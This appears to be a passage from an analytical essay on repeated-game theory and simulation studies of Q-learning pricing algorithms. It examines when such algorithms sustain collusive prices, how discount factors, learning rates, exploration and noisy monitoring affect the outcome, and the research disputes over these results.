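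In Green and Porter's model, firms keep output low as long as the price stays above a threshold. If the price falls below it, they start a price war by producing more, then return to low output after a while. They start the price war even if weak demand caused the drop, because otherwise a firm could overproduce and blame the low price on weak demand.

The donation game gives a simple version. Suppose both players see a bad signal with probability f after mutual cooperation and with a higher probability d after one player defects. After a bad signal, both defect for n rounds and then resume cooperating. Comparing the saving c with the expected cost of a more likely punishment gives the condition

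γ + γ² + … + γⁿ > c / [(d − f)(b − c) − fc]

provided the denominator is positive. With perfect signals (d = 1, f = 0), this reproduces the threshold for Win-Stay Lose-Shift if punishment lasts one round and the one for Grim Trigger if it lasts forever. The table shows how noise changes them for b = 5 and c = 1.

| Bad signal after cooperation / after a defection | One round of punishment | Permanent punishment |
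|---|---|---|
| 0% / 100% | γ > 0.25 | γ > 0.20 |
| 10% / 90% | γ > 0.32 | γ > 0.24 |
| 10% / 50% | γ > 0.67 | γ > 0.40 |
| 10% / 30% | impossible | γ > 0.59 |

Permanent punishment requires the least patience to deter cheating, but with a 10% chance of a false alarm each round, it ends cooperation for good after ten rounds on average. With one-round punishments at the same error rate, the players cooperate in about 91% of rounds. When signals are noisy, patience therefore both makes cooperation possible and allows shorter punishments, which sacrifice less cooperation when nobody has cheated.

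People also seem to cooperate less when evidence is noisy. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that noisy payoffs reduced cooperation in a laboratory version of the repeated game.

### Q-learners that see only the price

Calzolari and colleagues tested whether Q-learners can collude in such a market. Two firms each choose an output between 70 and 105, where 100 is the competitive equilibrium and 75 is perfect collusion. Demand is high or low with equal probability, and each learner's state is the previous price. The discount factor is 0.95 and the learning rate 0.15. Exploration fades over time, and a run ends when neither learner's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds.

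The table shows the average profit gain over 1,000 runs, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the profit from perfect collusion.

| Each firm sees | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' past outputs | 84% | 80% |
| Only the past price | 90% | 76% |

Random demand lowers the learners' gain by about 4 points if they see outputs and by about 13 if they see only the price. Calzolari and colleagues attribute the difference, about 9 points, to imperfect monitoring. With larger demand shocks, the difference is about 18 points, but the gain is still 72%.

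With constant demand, the price reveals the rival's output exactly, so the learners lose no relevant information by seeing only the price. Yet they earn more when they see only the price, even though this doesn't improve their incentives. Calzolari and colleagues suggest that this is because the table of estimates has 555 entries instead of 3,375, so the learners explore each entry more often, or because simpler strategies are easier to coordinate. In the noisy market, remembering three past prices instead of one reduced the gain to 64.5%, probably because the larger table was harder to learn.

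To see whether the firms punished cheating, the researchers forced one of them to raise its output for one round. The other responded by raising its own, and both gradually returned to low output. A learner that remembers only one price cannot count the rounds of a price war. The war ends gradually because the average strategy responds to a low price with an increase in output small enough that the price partly recovers, which makes the next response milder.

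This pattern is an average over pairs whose strategies varied considerably, so it does not show that every pair relied on punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) identifies three types of policy that can produce high prices among Q-learners, one of which, naive collusion, involves no punishment. It also notes that Abada and Lambin attribute outcomes that look collusive to imperfect exploration.

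The profit gain ranged from 65% to over 80% across a wide grid of learning rates and exploration schedules. These results show that patient learners can collude despite noisy evidence, but the researchers never varied the discount factor, so we can't tell how much patience collusion requires.

### Which horizon suits which kind of ignorance

When agents do not know which game they are playing and cannot affect later rounds, no discount factor γ is better than another. Agents need a higher γ when they cannot see a partner's past actions. A lower γ can work better when states with different futures look the same to an agent, as in the navigation task.

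Better information about payoffs does not always help cooperation either. *Imperfect information, algorithmic price discrimination, and collusion*, by Peiseler, Rasch and Shekhar, analyzes firms that receive private signals about customers' preferences. More precise signals make collusion easier to sustain up to a point, then harder. As in the uncertain dilemma, more knowledge can make defection more tempting.

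When a learner sees only a noisy price, a rival's cheating is harder to detect, so sustaining collusion takes more patience, meaning a higher discount factor γ. But the learner also uses a single estimate for rounds that follow cheating and rounds that follow weak demand, and a high γ could amplify any resulting error. Repeating Calzolari and colleagues' simulations at several discount factors and noise levels could show which effect is stronger. If the detection problem matters more, the discount factor at which collusion begins should rise with the noise. Collusion should instead weaken at high discount factors if estimation errors matter more, even when the learners have enough extra time to offset their slower learning.

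## Pricing algorithms as a test of both parameters

The firms that learned to hold back output in Calzolari and colleagues' experiment were cooperating at their customers' expense. Competing sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma because they all earn more if they all charge a high price, but each earns even more by undercutting the rest. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) uses a market with two sellers and two prices, the competitive price of 1.47 and a price of 1.93 that maximises the sellers' joint profit. The table gives one seller's profit per round.

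| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.93 | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

Charging 1.93 is the cooperative action. By the earlier formulas, Grim Trigger is stable here above γ = 0.21 and Win-Stay Lose-Shift above 0.27, so even fairly myopic sellers could keep prices high. Economists usually call high prices collusion only if a threat of punishment sustains them. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it might not cover programs that learned to collude without communicating.

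### The market and the learners

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether Q-learners would do this. Their two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

exp[(2 − p₁)/0.25] / (exp[(2 − p₁)/0.25] + exp[(2 − p₂)/0.25] + 1)

The final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. They make up 6% of the total if both sellers charge the competitive price and 27% if both charge 1.93.

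Each seller chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and remembers both prices from the previous round. It can therefore face 225 situations, and it keeps a table of 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. Each estimate starts at what the price would earn if the rival always chose at random. The sellers are ε-greedy with γ = 0.95, and their exploration rate starts at 1 and falls as exp(−kt), where t is the number of rounds so far.

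Calvano and colleagues combined 100 learning rates from 0.025 to 0.25 with 100 values of k up to 0.00002, and ran 1,000 pairs per combination. Runs again ended after 100,000 rounds without a change of strategy, a point that pairs in the middle of the grid reached after 850,000 rounds on average. The researchers then calculated the profit gain:

Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π̄ is a seller's average profit at the end of the run, π_N is the competitive profit (0.223) and π_M is the profit at the joint-profit price (0.338). A gain of 85% therefore means a profit of about 0.320 per round. Small gains mean little because the exact competitive price is not among the 15 prices, and two sellers that both choose the nearest price above it gain 12%.

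### What each parameter changes

The learning rate made little difference. The gain was between 70% and 90% across the whole grid. It tended to be highest when α was low and exploration faded slowly, although lowering α or slowing the fade too much reduced it. A very low α probably reduced the gain because the estimates still depended heavily on their starting values. At k = 0.000004, random exploration updates each estimate about 20 times, after which the starting value keeps 4% of its weight at α = 0.15 but 60% at α = 0.025.

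The discount factor mattered much more. With α = 0.15 and k = 0.000004, the gain was 85% at γ = 0.95 and fell smoothly to 16% at γ = 0.35, barely more than the price grid alone can produce. Theory predicts a fall, but the gain began falling well above γ = 0.40, roughly the value below which Grim Trigger cannot sustain the joint-profit price when sellers have 15 possible prices. Risk dominance may partly explain this. In the two-price market, high prices are sustainable above γ = 0.21 but risk-dominant only above γ = 0.54.

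Below γ = 0.35 the gain rose again slightly, which no theory of punishment predicts. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the speed of learning is responsible. Once estimates have settled, a new reward has a relative weight of α(1−γ), which is 0.0075 at γ = 0.95 but 0.15 at γ = 0. Fast updating can disrupt learning while the rival is still exploring. The same confound appeared in the first section, where raising γ at a fixed α also slowed learning. One could test this explanation by running the myopic sellers with a much lower α and enough extra exploration to remove the influence of their starting estimates.

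### One forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price for one round, much as in the output experiment. If both sellers had been charging 1.78, the other then cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the first cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The seller that cut first lost 3–4% of its discounted profit, and cutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

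None of the pairs used Grim Trigger, as one would expect of learners that explore.

den Boer and colleagues object that this pattern does not prove that the sellers deter each other. Their counterexample uses two policies in the two-price market. Seller 1 undercuts only after a round in which it alone undercut, and seller 2 only after a round in which seller 1 alone did. If seller 1 has to cut its price once, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one, exactly as in the experiment. But seller 2 could undercut in every round and seller 1 would never respond.

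The counterexample is correct, but such lopsided pairs can't have been common. In a lopsided pair, the forced price cut would fall on the unpunished seller about half the time, and it would then be profitable. Fewer than 5% of forced cuts were profitable, so lopsided pairs probably made up no more than about a tenth of the total.

A more direct test checks whether each seller's final policy is a best reply to the other's. With 15 prices, about half of the pairs passed this test along the path they actually followed, and sellers earned on average only 0.2% less than a best reply would have. In the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues found that 41% of pairs ended in Win-Stay Lose-Shift, 2% in Grim Trigger, and 53% in policies that were not an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so high prices were more common than the equilibria that are supposed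 to explain them.

### High prices without any punishment

A seller with γ = 0 ignores the future, so the threat of a later price war can't deter it from undercutting its rival. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) found that such sellers can still end up charging close to the monopoly price. In the paper's market, two sellers offer the same product at a cost of 2, and customers will pay up to 10 and buy from whoever is cheaper. Competition should push the price down to just above 2.

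The prices the sellers reached depended on how they updated their estimates. *Asynchronous* learners, like ordinary Q-learners, update only the estimate for the price they charged. *Synchronous* learners also work out what every other price would have earned against the rival's price, and update all their estimates. The synchronous sellers quickly reached the competitive price, but the asynchronous ones settled far above it.

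Suppose both sellers charge 8 and split the customers, so each earns 3. A seller that cut its price to 7 would earn 5. But if it tried 7 early on, when its rival charged less, it sold nothing, and its estimate for 7 may have dropped below 3. In that case it has no reason to try 7 again. The rival is in the same position, so both stay at 8. A synchronous learner would find after one round that 7 would have earned it 5.

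Sellers need to know a lot about the market to do this calculation, but Asker and colleagues found that much less knowledge also helps. They gave asynchronous learners only the information that demand falls as price rises. A seller that sells nothing at 7 can then infer that it would also have sold nothing at 8. These inferences lowered prices far more than random experimentation did.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, attribute Asker and colleagues' result to the way the sellers explored. Those sellers tried new prices because their starting estimates were very high, rather than through random choices. When Calvano and colleagues used random exploration and neutral starting estimates in a similar market, memoryless sellers almost always reached the lowest price above cost. Myopic sellers with memory also priced competitively, and prices rose only as γ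 increased.

The two groups seem to disagree about whether experimentation works because they tested different amounts of it. Asker and colleagues combined it with the high starting estimates and continued it for twice as long as the sellers would otherwise have taken to settle. In the memoryless simulations by Calvano and colleagues, each seller made about 2,500 random choices, or nearly 170 per price, which is plenty to discover that undercutting is profitable.

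Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied learning programs that operate batteries and concluded that their apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophistication. They also found that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening during learning. The coupled cycles of memoryless learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma likewise disappear if the agents explore enough.

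A high price at low γ is therefore a sign of poor learning. High prices at high γ may also come from poor learning, at least where sellers begin with inflated estimates. In their 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues found that patient sellers with high starting estimates and no random exploration colluded almost perfectly. Since myopic sellers also set high prices under these conditions, that result alone can't show that punishment kept prices high.

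### Do the profits arrive in time?

Even genuine collusion may come too late to add much to a seller's discounted profit. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that at γ = 0.95, everything a seller earns after the first 165 rounds adds less than 0.1% to that profit. The sellers need at least 400,000 rounds to settle, and they choose almost every price in the first 165 rounds at random.

They do earn 0.280 in those rounds, more than the competitive profit of 0.223, but only because most of the 15 prices are above the competitive price. If the prices were spread evenly around the competitive price, choosing at random would earn 22% less than competition.

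The wait is hard to shorten. While the rival still explores a lot, punishment can't deter anyone, because the rival's next price hardly depends on what the seller did. In the two-price market at γ = 0.95, Win-Stay Lose-Shift becomes stable only once the exploration rate is below 0.29. With k = 0.000004 that takes about 308,000 rounds. Letting exploration fade faster brings the date forward but leaves too little time to learn:

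| Decay rate k | Round at which Win-Stay Lose-Shift becomes stable | Pairs that end in Win-Stay Lose-Shift or Grim Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |

Making the sellers more patient doesn't solve the problem either. For round 400,000 to matter, γ would have to be about 0.999975. But the profit gain falls as γ approaches 1, and in the two-price market the share of pairs that reach a collusive equilibrium goes to zero. Slow learning is a likely cause. At α = 0.15, halving the error in an estimate takes about 92 updates at γ = 0.95 and about 185,000 at γ = 0.999975. Den Boer and colleagues report that multiplying rewards by 1−γ did not help, which is consistent with slow learning because scaling rewards doesn't change how fast the error shrinks.

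How damaging this is depends on what γ stands for. If it is the seller's own patience, the experiment makes little commercial sense. At an annual interest rate of 3.7%, a discount factor of 0.95 per round means one price change every 17 months, so 850,000 rounds would take more than a million years. But γ can also be just a program setting. As in Jiang and colleagues' work on planning, the discount factor used for learning can be lower than the one used to evaluate the result. A firm that changed its price every minute could run the program at γ = 0.95 and finish in about 19 months, including roughly 100,000 rounds of random prices. This would be expensive, but the firm would still value the profits it earned afterwards.

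Calvano and colleagues had anticipated the objection and suggested that firms might train their programs in simulation first. To test this, they gave each trained seller a new partner. The gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a seller had learned worked only with its old partner. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to the same level. Den Boer and colleagues reply that a firm cannot learn its real customers' demand in a simulation.

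Faster algorithms are a more promising answer. Calvano and colleagues (2023) report that Kevin Frick's actor-critic learners, which need no knowledge of the market, learn genuine collusion much faster than Q-learners. An algorithm would still have to learn about 2,400 times as fast to need 165 rounds instead of 400,000.

### If sellers could choose their own settings

In almost all of these simulations, both sellers run the same program with the same parameters. A real seller could choose differently, and den Boer and colleagues show that it might want to. Their alternative is Exp3, a standard rule that doesn't use the rival's past prices. It keeps a discounted total of each price's profits, giving more weight to profits from rarely chosen prices to compensate, and chooses prices with high totals more often. The table shows the row seller's profit gain at γ = 0.9999, this time measured over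 the whole discounted run instead of at the end.

| | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses Exp3 | 37% | 62% |
| Seller uses Q-learning | 26% | 49% |

The choice between Q-learning and Exp3 is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. A seller earns more with Exp3 whichever program its rival uses, but two sellers earn more if both use Q-learning than if both use Exp3. At γ = 0.95 the four payoffs are nearly equal, since neither program learns much in 165 rounds.

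The journal version, *Artificial Collusion* (2026), goes further and argues that Q-learners collude only if competitors commit to the same algorithm, start time, parameters and set of prices, and that so much synchronization suggests an explicit cartel agreement. The evidence from Exp3 supports the claim about algorithms but bears less on the one about parameters. Siegieda (2026) notes that most research on sellers that differ compares different classes of algorithm.

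Calvano and colleagues suggested treating α, the decay of exploration and the starting estimates as strategic choices of the firms, but kept them fixed. For owners who care only about long-run profit, some of the incentives are easy to work out, including those for choosing γ in the two-price market. A myopic program with accurate estimates always undercuts, so both sellers earn 0.223. Two patient programs earn 0.338 if they learn to collude and 0.223 if they don't. An owner therefore never loses by choosing a patient program and may gain.

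The learning rate is different because it matters who adapts first. In the one-shot donation game, a fast learner profited at a slow learner's expense, and a seller without memory would have the same incentive to learn quickly. When one seller explores, its random prices also make it harder for the other to learn. Owners who ignore this effect could set exploration higher than is best for them jointly. These incentives could conflict, so analyzing each one separately does not show which settings competing firms would end up with.

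### What survives a change of algorithm

The clearest difference is between myopic sellers and patient sellers with memory. High prices persist among the patient sellers under several changes that eliminate them among myopic sellers.

| Change | Myopic sellers | Patient sellers with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough random exploration | Competitive prices | More than 80% of monopoly profit |
| Synchronous updates | Competitive prices | Above competitive, but well below the asynchronous level |
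| More sellers | Almost competitive with five | Profit gain of 64% with three and 56% with four |

The entries come from different markets, so only comparisons within a row are informative. The first row is from Calvano and colleagues' 2023 paper, and the second is from Asker and colleagues. The third combines results for five myopic sellers in Asker and colleagues' market with results for the patient sellers in the 2020 experiment.

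The middle row is the hardest test, because synchronous sellers don't miss opportunities by not trying them. Their prices still stay above the competitive level, which suggests that patience and memory support some real collusion. Calvano and colleagues add that Asker and colleagues programmed these sellers to expect competitive behaviour from rivals, which should have made collusion harder. But Asker and colleagues also ran patient sellers without memory, who cannot punish rivals, and conclude from the comparison that a significant part of the excess price has nothing to do with punishment.

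Results for more capable algorithms are less clear. Frick's actor-critic learners collude, as do Bertrand and colleagues' deep Q-learners in self-play, but den Boer and colleagues cite work by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in which more sophisticated algorithms defected to competitive prices. Comparisons with people are also mixed. Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners mostly cooperated less than people did, but they also cite a market experiment by Tobias Werner, one of the coauthors, in which pricing algorithms could be more collusive than people.

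Field evidence can't settle the role of either parameter. Bertrand and colleagues describe a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which pricing software raised profit margins only where several competitors had adopted it. This result would be expected whether the programs had learned to cooperate or had all failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Since firms rarely disclose how their software works, outsiders also don't know what discount factor or learning rate it uses, or whether it has either.
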